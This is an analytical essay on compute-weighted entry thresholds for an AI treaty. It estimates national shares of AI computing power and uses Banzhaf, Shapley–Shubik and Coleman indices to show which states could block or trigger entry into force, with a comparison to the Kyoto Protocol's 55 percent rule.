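# Veto power and pivotal states when an AI treaty's entry into force depends on shares of compute

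## What is a compute-weighted entry threshold, and who holds the compute?

A compute-weighted entry threshold is a clause in an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty under which the treaty takes effect only once the states that have ratified it together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. The clause therefore also determines which states can prevent the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. This blocking power matters more than usual for AI because, by a recent estimate, about 72 percent of the computing power has gone to the United States. A country with that share can block the treaty at almost any threshold a drafter would consider.

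### How a treaty comes into force

States usually join a large treaty by first signing it and later ratifying it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but signature does not generally bind it to the terms. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows domestic approval. In the United States, approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is hard to get, and presidents have signed a number of treaties that the country never ratified.

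A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force, and its text sets the conditions for that. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications, and Luxembourg's counts as much as the United States'. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, required sixty. It reached that number in April 2002 and entered into force in July, without the United States, China, Russia or India. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

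A weighted threshold adds up shares of something instead. Shipping conventions have used shares of the world's merchant tonnage, and the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, used shares of carbon dioxide emissions. Here the weight is a state's compute share: the percentage of the world's AI computing capacity that the treaty counts as that state's. Write wᵢ for the share of state i, so that the shares of all states in the world, members or not, add up to 100. Write q for the threshold, the minimum combined share that the ratifying states must hold. If R is the set of states that have ratified, the treaty enters into force when

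Σ wᵢ ≥ q, summing over every state i in R.

The formula sets no minimum number of states in R. With q at 50, one state holding 60 percent of the compute could satisfy it alone, creating a treaty with a single party. Drafters can guard against this by adding a head-count condition, which separately requires a minimum number of states to ratify, whatever their size.

### Veto holders, sufficient states and pivotal ratifiers

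Suppose there are only three states, A, B and C, with shares of 50, 30 and 20, and that the threshold is 60.

State A is a veto holder because the others cannot reach the threshold without it. B and C together have 50, which is 10 short. In general, a state is a veto holder when its share w is greater than 100 − q, where q is the threshold. Neither B nor C qualifies, since A can reach 60 with either of them.

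A sufficient state is one whose share alone reaches the threshold (w ≥ q). State A is not sufficient, so although it can block the treaty, it cannot bring it into force by itself.

The third term, pivotal ratifier, means a state whose ratification decides whether the treaty enters into force, given which states have already ratified or refused. If A has ratified and C has refused for good, B is pivotal, because the total is 50 without it and 80 with it. If C had ratified instead, A and C would have had 70 between them, the treaty would already be in force, and B's decision would not affect its start. B's share is the same in both cases, so whether B is pivotal depends on other states' decisions as well as on its own share. A state with a fairly small share can therefore be pivotal, and can lose that position if another state changes its mind.

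Moving the threshold changes who holds a veto. At 75 percent, B gains one too, since A and C together hold only 70 percent. At 85 percent, all three have one. At 50 percent, A can bring the treaty into force alone but loses its veto, because B and C can now bring it into force without A. If the text required "more than" 50 percent rather than "at least" 50 percent, A would keep its veto but could no longer bring the treaty into force alone.

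At any threshold, a state with more than half of the world's compute can block the treaty's entry into force, meet the threshold alone, or do either. A state with 72 percent, for example, has a veto at any threshold above 28 percent.

### What compute is, and why a drafter might weight states by it

Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a research note for the US Federal Reserve, also includes network resources, and covers both training, in which developers build a model from data, and inference, in which the finished model is used. Most of the capacity that matters is in specialised chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) decided whether to count an unfamiliar chip by looking for features such as circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, fast memory, and support for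 the short number formats that AI training uses.

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a count of compute needs a common unit, and a widely used one is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

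If a treaty on advanced AI needed only a set number of ratifications, sixty states with hardly any AI chips could bring it into force without binding any state that builds advanced AI. A compute threshold delays entry into force until states holding a set share of compute have ratified. Haag regards compute as the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI. Governments also have some hope of checking each other's compute figures, because chips are physical objects that cross borders, draw power and occupy buildings. They would not have that hope with a weight such as "AI capability". Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could gather intelligence on each other's compute capacity, and that doing so might make future international agreements on AI easier to verify.

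Compute has real defects as a proxy for AI strength. Haag points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models performed at or near the American level on several benchmarks even though China had far less high-end compute. Installed capacity can also exceed the capacity in use. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle, and a rule that counts chips would give the idle ones full weight. Still, a treaty needs a weight that its parties can debate using evidence, and it is hard to think of another measure of AI strength that meets this need as well.

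### The distribution of compute

The most recent estimate is based on trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an October 2026 release, reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs data can support such an estimate because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable component. A Taiwanese news report on the release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, says the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, which would mean the American lead was still growing. That figure is second-hand, since Epoch's own summary does not include it.

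An older count that used a different method gave a similar result. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China at 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) The count is based on a list of individual machines drawn from company announcements, press reports and existing rankings. Pilz and colleagues, who describe the method, estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, but they believe the split between countries is broadly representative.

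The two counts of the American share are within three points of each other, but China's share is 10 percent in one and 15 percent in the other. Part of that gap may come from the units used. Pilz and colleagues give the American machines in their data as 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and the Chinese ones as 110,000, or 1.9 × 10²⁰. The American lead is nearly eight to one in the first unit and less than five to one in the second. Counting chips without regard to speed would raise China's share further. According to the Taiwanese report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but a large proportion are slower models, partly because of American export controls. Basing the treaty's threshold on "AI chips" instead of "computing capacity" would therefore nearly double China's weight.

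Few figures are published for other countries. Haag puts the European Union's share at 4.8 percent. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also put it below 5 percent in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They add that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. The last row of the table below gives shares for some individual countries, derived from the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025), which contains the figures behind the charts in Haag's note.

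| Count | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, compute since 2022, from customs records | 72% | about 10% | about 18% together |
| Epoch AI, known GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% together |
| Haag, known AI supercomputers, to July 2025 | 74% | 14% | European Union 4.8% |
| Federal Reserve chart data, July 2025 (shares worked out from the totals) | 64% | 20.5% | Germany 1.5%, Japan 1.1%, France 0.9%, Italy 0.7%, United Kingdom 0.5%, all others 10.8% |

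The last two rows should match, since they come from the same note and use the same Epoch data, but they do not. The difference matters little for the United States, which has a veto under most thresholds with either 64 or 74 percent of compute, but it could matter for China. If the threshold is 80 percent, a state needs more than 20 percent for a veto. China has slightly more than that in the chart data and much less in every other count.

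Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Haag, for separate reasons, calls the available indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable. Negotiators of a treaty that uses these shares should expect disputes to center on the Chinese figure. China might have reasons to argue for a higher figure, which would give it more weight in the threshold, or a lower one, which would draw less attention to where the chips came from.

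The Gulf states, South Korea and India fall under "all others" in that data, and most of what sources report about them is planned capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea as of mid-2026. Epoch's 2025 list includes a 3-gigawatt project there, a 1-gigawatt project in India, several projects in Saudi Arabia and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch's very rough estimate for the full Abu Dhabi campus, due around 2030, is 20 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twenty times the total Pilz and colleagues counted in the United States in March 2025, though American capacity will also have grown enormously by 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the Emirates take 22 months to go from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, before any delay from the war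 in Iran. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the United States to keep its leading position while several economies in Asia and the Middle East expand.

The shares above count chips by location, but a treaty could equally count them by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other American companies, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, own additional compute, and some of the compute these firms own is abroad. If a Gulf state hosts an American company's data centre, a location rule would credit that compute to the Gulf state, while an ownership rule would credit it to the United States. Neither rule measures how much compute a government can control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply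 chain but Swiss territory to only one. They find the reverse pattern in Vietnam, and warn that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. Customers can also rent chips over the internet that they neither own nor host.

However the treaty counts compute, it must specify when shares are measured. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, some 70 percent of the capacity in place at any moment is less than a year old. If the United States took only half of one year's additions, its share would drop from 72 percent to about 57. The Rome Statute took almost four years to go from adoption to its sixtieth ratification. Over four years at the current pace, world capacity would grow more than a hundredfold, so a table of shares fixed on the day of adoption would cover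 less than 1 percent of the compute in existence. The parties could avoid this by keeping the table up to date, but then no state could know in advance how much its ratification would count.

### The eight-holder example

Calculating who has power under a given threshold requires a complete list of shares that adds up to 100 percent, and the published estimates do not give one. The calculations below therefore use a simplified case with eight holders of compute. The United States has 72 percent and China has 10 percent, as in Epoch's customs-based estimate. The other six have 3 percent each.

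The six shares of 3 percent are assumptions and do not stand for particular countries. They are probably too large for most of the real candidates. Germany, the largest of the smaller holders in the Federal Reserve's data, had about half as much. The European Union would have more if its members ratified as a bloc. In reality, the 18 percent is spread unevenly over a longer list of states. Most governments have almost no compute and would matter only to a condition that counts ratifying states.

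Equal shares keep the arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. They do not affect whether the United States holds a veto, which depends only on its 72 percent share and the threshold. The results for China and the small holders are less robust because they depend on how the other 18 percent is split.

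## How do thresholds of 50, 67 and 80 percent distribute blocking power?

With 72 percent of the world's compute, the United States can block a treaty at all three thresholds. At 50 and 67 percent it can also bring the treaty into force alone, so each state has the same power under either threshold. At 80 percent it needs partners, which gives China and the smaller holders some power. How much they have depends on details that may look minor in a draft, such as whether the treaty also requires a minimum number of ratifications and whether its table of shares lists China at 10 or 20 percent.

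### The veto test and the sufficiency test

A state with share w has a veto when w > 100 − q, because all the other states together then fall short of the threshold q. It is sufficient, meaning it can meet the threshold alone, when w ≥ q. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the same two conditions for weighted voting in general and calls a member with w ≥ q a dictator. That term fits only if the member also has a veto, and a sufficient state can lack one when the threshold is 50 percent or less.

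In the eight-holder example, the seven holders other than the United States have 28 percent between them. That is 22 points short of a threshold of 50, 39 short of 67 and 52 short of 80, so the United States has a veto at all three. It also passes the sufficiency test at 50 and 67, but is 8 points short at 80.

A higher threshold makes the American veto more durable. With a threshold of 50 percent, the United States would lose its veto if its share of world compute fell to 50 percent. With a threshold of 67 percent, it would keep the veto until its share fell to 33 percent, and with a threshold of 80 percent, until its share fell to 20 percent. If the parties keep the table of shares up to date, those shares could change quickly at the current growth of world capacity. If the United States took only 40 percent of one year's additions, its share would fall from 72 percent to just under 50,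 and a treaty with a threshold of 50 percent could enter into force without it. If it took none of that year's additions, it would still have almost 22 percent, enough for a veto with a threshold of 80 percent.

China's position depends much more on how the treaty counts compute. If China's share is the 10 percent that Epoch AI derives from customs records, it has a veto only at thresholds above 90 percent. The larger published figures of 15, 18 and 20.5 percent would lower that cutoff to 85, 82 and 79.5 percent, so only the last, from the Federal Reserve's chart data, would give China a veto at 80 percent. Adding smuggled chips to the customs-based figure would probably not be enough for a veto at 80 percent. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of the Chinese total in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but doubts that they amount to the millions needed to close much of the gap with the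 large American owners.

States can also block as a group, and the test is the same with the group's combined share in place of w. At 50 and 67 percent, the seven other holders cannot block the treaty even if all of them refuse. At 80 percent, a group needs more than 20 percent of compute to block. China could do so with any four of the six small holders, for a combined 22 percent. Without China, all six small holders have only 18 percent, which is too little to block.

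### Why 50 and 67 percent are the same rule

A winning coalition is a set of states whose ratifications together satisfy every condition for entry into force. Its members need not agree on anything except to ratify. Eight holders can form 2⁸ = 256 sets, counting the empty one. At a threshold of either 50 or 67 percent, the winning coalitions are the 128 sets that include the United States.

Two voting rules are equivalent if they have the same winning coalitions. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, makes the general point that one rule can be represented by many combinations of weights and quotas. At today's compute shares, every threshold above 28 and up to 72 percent produces the same winning coalitions, so raising the threshold from 50 to 67 percent would not change who decides.

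Under either threshold, the other seven holders are what Napel calls null players, members whose presence or absence never affects the outcome. China's ratification would bind China, which may be the main thing the other parties want from it, but would not affect when the treaty enters into force.

Above 72 the list begins to change, and it changes in steps:

- Up to 75, the United States needs any one partner, and a holder of 3 percent will do as well as China.
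- Above 75 and up to 78, it needs either China or two small holders.
- Above 78 and up to 81, it needs either China or three small holders.

A threshold of 80 percent falls in the last of these bands. The United States and three small holders together hold 81 percent of compute, so the treaty can enter into force without China. A drafter who wants entry into force to require both leading AI powers would need to set the threshold above 90 percent or name them in the text.

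### Power indices

Under an 80 percent rule, the treaty still cannot enter into force without the United States, but the United States now needs other states to reach the threshold. China is more useful to it than a small holder of compute is, but how much more is unknown, and compute shares alone are a poor guide. Le Tensorer and Merlin, in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC* (the United Nations climate convention), illustrate this with three shareholders who decide by majority. If they own 51, 1 and 48 percent, the largest decides everything, and the owner of 48 percent is as powerless as the owner of 1 percent. If the shares shift slightly to 49, 2 and 49 percent, any two can carry a decision and all three have equal power.

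Power indices measure a state's power by counting the winning coalitions in which it is decisive, meaning that the coalition would be a losing one if that state had not ratified. The count does not cover withdrawal from a treaty already in force. Here dᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which state i is decisive, W is the number of all winning coalitions, and n is the number of states.

**The Banzhaf index** is a state's share of all decisive memberships:

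Banzhaf index of i = dᵢ ÷ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) traces the idea to Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist who in 1946 was working out how countries should vote in a world assembly. Hardly anyone took it up. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at it again in 1965 in "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", and three years later applied it to American presidential elections in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*. Banzhaf was mainly interested in the ratio of one member's count to another's. Later writers divided each member's count by the total, so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

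**The power to prevent action** divides the same count by the number of winning coalitions:

Power to prevent action of i = dᵢ ÷ W

State i's power to stop entry into force can be measured as the fraction of winning coalitions that would fail without it. A veto holder scores exactly 1 because no coalition can win without it. The measure comes from the sociologist James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which paired it with a measure of the power to initiate action, which for a treaty means bringing it into force. This second measure is dᵢ divided by the number of losing coalitions, 2ⁿ − W, and gives the fraction of them that state i could turn into winning ones by joining.

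**The Shapley–Shubik index** takes account of order. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Imagine the states ratifying one at a time until all have done so, and note which one completes the threshold. The index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that state is i:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = Σ (s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!

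The sum runs over every winning coalition in which i is decisive. Here s is the number of states in the coalition, and s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. The formula counts the orders in which the other s − 1 members ratify first, in any sequence, followed by i and then the remaining states.

Coleman objected to this index on two grounds. It treats voting as bargaining over a fixed prize, whereas most collective decisions are about whether to take an action whose consequences can't be divided up. It also weights coalitions differently according to their size, which Coleman saw no reason to do. These objections are only partly persuasive for a treaty. Coleman's first point fits ratification, because the text is settled by then and there is usually no prize to split. But ratifications arrive one after another over months or years. Napel describes the member who completes a majority as the least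 enthusiastic of those whose support it needs, and so the one the others most have to win over with concessions. A government whose ratification would complete a threshold is in much the same position, so it seems sensible to calculate both indices.

The Banzhaf and Coleman measures treat every set of ratifiers as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which states could ratify as equally likely. They all describe the rule without accounting for what governments want. Coleman thought such an analysis could help predict behaviour but was not enough by itself.

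### The eight-holder example at 80 percent

At thresholds of 50 and 67 percent, the United States is decisive in all 128 winning coalitions and no one else is decisive in any. It therefore scores 100 percent on both indices and has a power to prevent action of 1, while the others score zero on all three measures.

At 80 percent, every winning coalition contains the United States plus at least 8 points from elsewhere. If China is in, its 10 points are enough, and each of the six small holders may be in or out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 winning coalitions. If China is out, at least three small holders have to be in. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, 15 to choose four, 6 to choose five and 1 to choose all six, which adds 42 coalitions for a total of 106.

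The decisive memberships follow:

- The United States is decisive in all 106, since the others have only 28 percent.
- China is decisive when the small holders in the coalition could not have done its job, which means that there are two of them or fewer. There is 1 such coalition with no small holder, 6 with one and 15 with two, making 22.
- A small holder is decisive only if China is out and exactly two of the other five small holders are in. There are 10 ways to choose those two.

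The decisive memberships total 106 + 22 + (6 × 10) = 188. The Banzhaf index is therefore 106 ÷ 188 = 56.4 percent for the United States, 22 ÷ 188 = 11.7 percent for China and 10 ÷ 188 = 5.3 percent for each small holder. Dividing each holder's decisive memberships by the 106 winning coalitions instead gives a power to prevent action of 1 for the United States, 0.21 for China and 0.09 for each small holder.

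The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of the 8! = 40,320 possible orders of ratification in which a given state completes the threshold. A small holder does so only if it ratifies fourth, after the United States and two other small holders. For each of the 10 possible pairs of other small holders, the three earlier states can ratify in 3! = 6 sequences and the four later ones in 4! = 24, so the small holder completes the threshold in 10 × 6 × 24 = 1,440 orders, or one in 28. China completes it after the United States alone (720 orders), the United States and one small holder (1,440), or the United States and two small holders (2,160), for a total of 4,320 orders, or three in 28. The United States completes it in the remaining 19 of every 28 orders. The index is therefore 67.9 percent for the United States, 10.7 percent for China and 3.6 percent for each small holder.

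The United States will be the state that completes the threshold unless it ratifies early. If it ratifies first, China and the small holders decide whether the treaty enters into force. The treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, but the United States can no longer block it after ratifying.

China has more than three times a small holder's compute but only about twice its Banzhaf index, because any three small holders can supply the missing 8 points as well as China can. China's 2 points beyond those 8 give it no additional power.

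### Who gains when the threshold rises from 67 to 80?

When the threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent, the United States keeps its full power to block the treaty but can no longer bring it into force alone. Its power to initiate action falls from 1 to 106 ÷ 150, or about 0.71. The drop in its Banzhaf index from 100 to 56.4 percent reflects this loss.

John Maynard Keynes made the same distinction in the 1940s, while representing Britain in the talks that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to Leech, the United States was going to have 33 percent of the votes and proposed an 80 percent threshold for major decisions. This would have given it a veto, since any group with more than 20 percent could block a decision. Keynes objected that the rule would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. The American side accepted this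 trade-off because it did not trust the new institutions, and the IMF has used special majorities ever since. Leech calculates that at the 85 percent threshold now required for the most important decisions, every member's power is close to zero on every measure, except for the American power to prevent action, which is total.

The United States already has a full veto under a 50 percent compute threshold. Raising the threshold to 80 percent would reduce its power to initiate a treaty and add no blocking power, except as insurance against a fall in its own share. It might still prefer 80 percent to avoid being the only party to a treaty that limits AI, but requiring a minimum number of ratifying states would also prevent that.

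Comparing Banzhaf shares across rules can also mislead, because the shares always add up to 100 percent while the total power they divide varies. Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to conclude from a higher share that a member has become more powerful. In their example, a committee of four needs three votes, and one member has no vote. The other three must all agree, so each has a Banzhaf share of one third. If the fourth member gets a vote, every share falls to a quarter, yet each of the original three is decisive in three of eight cases, up from two.

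Le Tensorer and Merlin's own results show that Banzhaf power can become more equal while a large state's power to block grows, so the Banzhaf index is the wrong measure to look at first if the concern is vetoes. They model a hypothetical climate treaty open to the whole world, with each country weighted by its share of 1995 emissions, of which the United States has 19 percent. As the threshold rises from 55 to 65 percent, the American Banzhaf index falls from 22.7 to 17.3 percent, but the American power to prevent action rises from 0.90 to 0.998. Le Tensorer and Merlin conclude that a higher threshold is one way to share power more equally, though they advise care in raising it so that the largest emitters cannot block everything.

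### Adding a head-count condition

Suppose the treaty also requires at least four of the eight holders to ratify. Napel calls a rule that imposes two tests the meet of two games, and its winning coalitions are those that pass both.

At 67 percent, the United States passes the compute test alone and needs any three other states to pass the head count. Of the 128 sets that include it, 1 has no other member, 7 have one other and 21 have two. Removing these leaves 99 winning coalitions, and the United States is decisive in all of them. Any other state is decisive when exactly two of the remaining six are also in, which happens in 15 coalitions. States are therefore decisive 99 + (7 × 15) = 204 times in total, which gives the United States a Banzhaf index of 48.5 percent and each of the others 7.4 percent, whether it is China or a state with 3 percent of compute.

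At 80 percent the result is the same. Even the three smallest holders add 9 points to the United States' share, bringing it to 81 percent, so any coalition of the United States and three others passes the compute test. The head count rules out the seven coalitions in which China's size mattered most, all of which would otherwise have won. These are the United States and China alone, and the two of them with one small holder.

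The United States still has its veto in all these cases, and its power to prevent action is still 1. A stricter head count lowers its power indices without changing this. If five of the eight states must ratify, the American Banzhaf index falls to 31.4 percent, and its Shapley–Shubik index falls from 62.5 to 50 percent. Shapley and Shubik noted a related effect in legislatures. When several bodies must all approve a measure, making one of them easier to block raises that body's share of the power. If all eight states must ratify, each has a veto and an index of 12.5 percent, so the United States can still stop the treaty but is no more powerful than any other state.

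The levelling of China and the small holders depends on the example having only eight states. A treaty open to all governments would also count ratifications from the many that have almost no compute. If the example gains four states with no compute and the treaty requires four ratifications out of twelve, China and the United States can meet the 80 percent compute test together, and two of the newcomers can supply the other two ratifications. China's Banzhaf index then recovers to 11.1 percent, nearly its level with no head count, compared with 5.5 percent for a small holder and 0.3 percent for a state with no compute.

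At a threshold of 67 percent, the United States still passes the compute test alone, so the treaty enters into force once any three of the other eleven states join it. Each of those eleven has an index of 1.8 percent, whether it is China, a state with 3 percent of the compute or a state with no AI chips. The United States has an index of 80 percent. A head-count condition in a real treaty would therefore do little to spread power among the states that have compute. It would still prevent the United States from being the sole party, at a threshold of 50 percent as much as at 80.

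### Different shares, and a bloc of small holders

The figures so far assume that the United States has 72 percent, but it might have less in future. Suppose its share were 60 percent, with China still at 10 and the six small holders at 5 each. At a threshold of 50 percent, nothing would change. At 67, the United States would no longer be sufficient alone. It would need 7 more points, from China or from two small holders, and its Banzhaf index would drop from 100 percent to 76.6. The 50 and 67 percent thresholds therefore distribute power identically only as long as the American share is at least 67 percent.

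At 80 percent, the United States would now need another 20 percentage points of compute. No single partner has that much, but China and two small holders together would be enough, as would four small holders. The American Banzhaf index falls to 38.7 percent. China's rises to 17.2 percent and its power to prevent action rises from 0.21 to 0.44, although its own compute has not changed. Every coalition that reaches 80 percent in this case has at least four members, so also requiring at least four members would change nothing, and China keeps its lead over the small holders.

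The current trend is in the other direction, toward a larger American share. If the overall American share rose to the 78 percent that 何 reports for newly acquired compute, with China still at 10 percent and the small holders at 2 percent each, the United States would be 2 points short of the 80 percent threshold, and any partner could supply them. China's Banzhaf index would fall to 0.7 percent, the same as a 2 percent holder's, and the American index would rise to 94.8 percent. If the American share reached 80 percent, the 80 percent threshold would distribute power exactly as the 50 percent threshold does. A threshold that makes partners matter today could therefore stop doing so within a year or two without any amendment to the treaty, if the table of shares is updated as holders acquire new chips.

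If the six small holders keep their original shares but ratify only together, as a bloc of 18 percent, nothing changes at the 50 and 67 percent thresholds. At 80 percent, the treaty needs the United States and either China or the bloc. The Banzhaf index is then 60 percent for the United States and 20 percent each for China and the bloc. Acting separately, the six had a combined 31.9 percent, so they lose power on this index by uniting, while China gains without changing how it acts. On the Shapley–Shubik index the six lose less, falling from 21.4 to 16.7 percent.

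Le Tensorer and Merlin got a somewhat different result when they treated the 25 countries then in the European Union as a single party in their climate model, with a threshold of 55 percent. The bloc's index was slightly higher than the sum of its members' (13.9 percent against 13.3), but China and Russia gained as well. There seems to be no general rule about whether forming a bloc gives its members more power. With compute, it depends mostly on whether the bloc's combined share crosses a critical level, which is 20 percent when the threshold is 80. The bloc's 18 percent falls short. If the United States had 60 percent and each of the six small holders had 5, the small holders' bloc would have 30 percent and a veto of its own. The United States and the bloc could then bring the treaty into force together with 90 percent, neither could do so with China alone, and China would have no power.

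The Federal Reserve's chart data has the opposite effect on China. It gives the United States 64 percent and China 20.5 percent, and the other 15.5 percent can be split evenly among six small holders. At 67 percent, as in the 60 percent case, the United States needs either China or two small holders. At 80 percent, both the United States and China have a veto, and their combined 84.5 percent is enough to bring the treaty into force. Each has half of the power on both indices, and the small holders have none. China's share is only half a point above the 20 percent needed for a veto, and published estimates of its share differ by far more than that. Across these tests, China's Banzhaf index at 80 percent ranges from zero to 50, while the United States keeps its veto in every test.

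The table gives the results for all of these cases, with each set of three figures in the order United States, China, and each small holder (or the bloc, where they form one). Without a head-count condition, a 50 percent threshold gives the United States all of the power in every case, so the table lists that threshold only for the original shares.

| Case | Threshold | Winning coalitions | Banzhaf index (%) | Shapley–Shubik index (%) | Power to prevent action |
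|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-holder example (72, 10, six with 3) | 50 or 67 | 128 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Eight-holder example | 80 | 106 | 56.4 / 11.7 / 5.3 | 67.9 / 10.7 / 3.6 | 1 / 0.21 / 0.09 |
| With a head count of four of the eight | 50, 67 or 80 | 99 | 48.5 / 7.4 / 7.4 | 62.5 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 1 / 0.15 / 0.15 |
| With four more states that have no compute, and a head count of four of the twelve | 67 | 1,981 | 80.0 / 1.8 / 1.8 | 75.0 / 2.3 / 2.3 | 1 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
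| The same twelve states and head count | 80 | 1,685 | 54.8 / 11.1 / 5.5 | 65.6 / 8.4 / 4.0 | 1 / 0.20 / 0.10 |
| United States 60, China 10, six with 5 | 67 | 121 | 76.6 / 4.4 / 3.2 | 76.8 / 5.4 / 3.0 | 1 / 0.06 / 0.04 |
| United States 60, China 10, six with 5 | 80 | 79 | 38.7 / 17.2 / 7.4 | 55.4 / 12.5 / 5.4 | 1 / 0.44 / 0.19 |
| United States 78, China 10, six with 2 | 67 | 128 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
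| United States 78, China 10, six with 2 | 80 | 127 | 94.8 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 87.5 / 1.8 / 1.8 | 1 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| United States 72, China 10, bloc of 18 | 67 | 4 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| United States 72, China 10, bloc of 18 | 80 | 3 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 66.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 | 1 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| United States 60, China 10, bloc of 30 | 80 | 2 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
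| Federal Reserve chart data (64, 20.5, six with about 2.6) | 67 | 121 | 76.6 / 4.4 / 3.2 | 76.8 / 5.4 / 3.0 | 1 / 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Federal Reserve chart data | 80 | 64 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |

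## Who held the power under the Kyoto Protocol's 55 percent rule?

No state had a veto under the Kyoto Protocol when negotiators adopted it in December 1997. To block the 55 percent threshold alone, a state needed more than 45 percent of the counted emissions, and the United States, the largest emitter, had 36.1 percent. But once the United States had refused to ratify, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, which had 17.4 percent. Under the same rule, Russia's share of power on the Banzhaf index is only about 9 percent. That figure is low partly because of how researchers set up the calculation and partly because of what a power index leaves out.

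### The two conditions in Article 25

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol set two conditions for entry into force. At least 55 parties to the United Nations climate convention had to ratify, and they had to include enough of the industrialised states listed in the convention's Annex I to account for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The treaty would enter into force on the ninetieth day after ratifications met both conditions. UNFCCC (1997), the record of the Kyoto conference, contains the article's text and the official emissions table.

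The requirement that 55 parties ratify was easy to meet. Developing countries had no emission limits under the Protocol, and many ratified early. Going by the dates in *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010), Iceland became the fifty-fifth party on 23 May 2002. The ratifying states then accounted for only 2.5 percent of the emissions counted toward the 55 percent threshold, so the 55-party requirement did nothing to ensure that large emitters took part.

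Article 25 fixed each state's weight according to the 1990 emissions it had reported to the convention by the day the protocol was adopted. Only 34 industrialised parties had reported by then. Ukraine had not, so it had no weight, although in the data that Le Tensorer and Merlin used it produced 4.9 percent of the group's emissions, more than the United Kingdom. Its ratification in April 2004 therefore counted toward the required number of parties but not toward the emissions threshold. If a compute treaty relied on states' own reports, a state that failed to report would likewise have no weight, and every other state's share would rise.

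### What the Banzhaf studies found

In response to the American rejection of the treaty in 2001, Wagner and Höhne (2001) calculated the Banzhaf index for Article 25 in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*. They found that the United States had more voting power than its share of emissions suggested, and that every other industrialised party had less than its share suggested.

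Le Tensorer and Merlin calculated how much power each party held, weighting parties by their share of 1990 emissions. They left out the requirement that at least 55 countries ratify, because more than 55 did so quickly. The 38 parties for which they had data can form about 275 billion coalitions, so they used an approximation by Dennis Leech that suits cases in which a few members hold most of the weight. It goes through the combinations of large members one by one and assumes that the combined weight of the small ones follows a bell curve.

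| Party | Share of emissions in the study (%) | Banzhaf index (%) | Index divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.0 | 50.8 | 1.45 |
| Russia | 16.6 | 9.2 | 0.56 |
| Japan | 7.8 | 6.5 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 7.1 | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Ukraine | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.83 |

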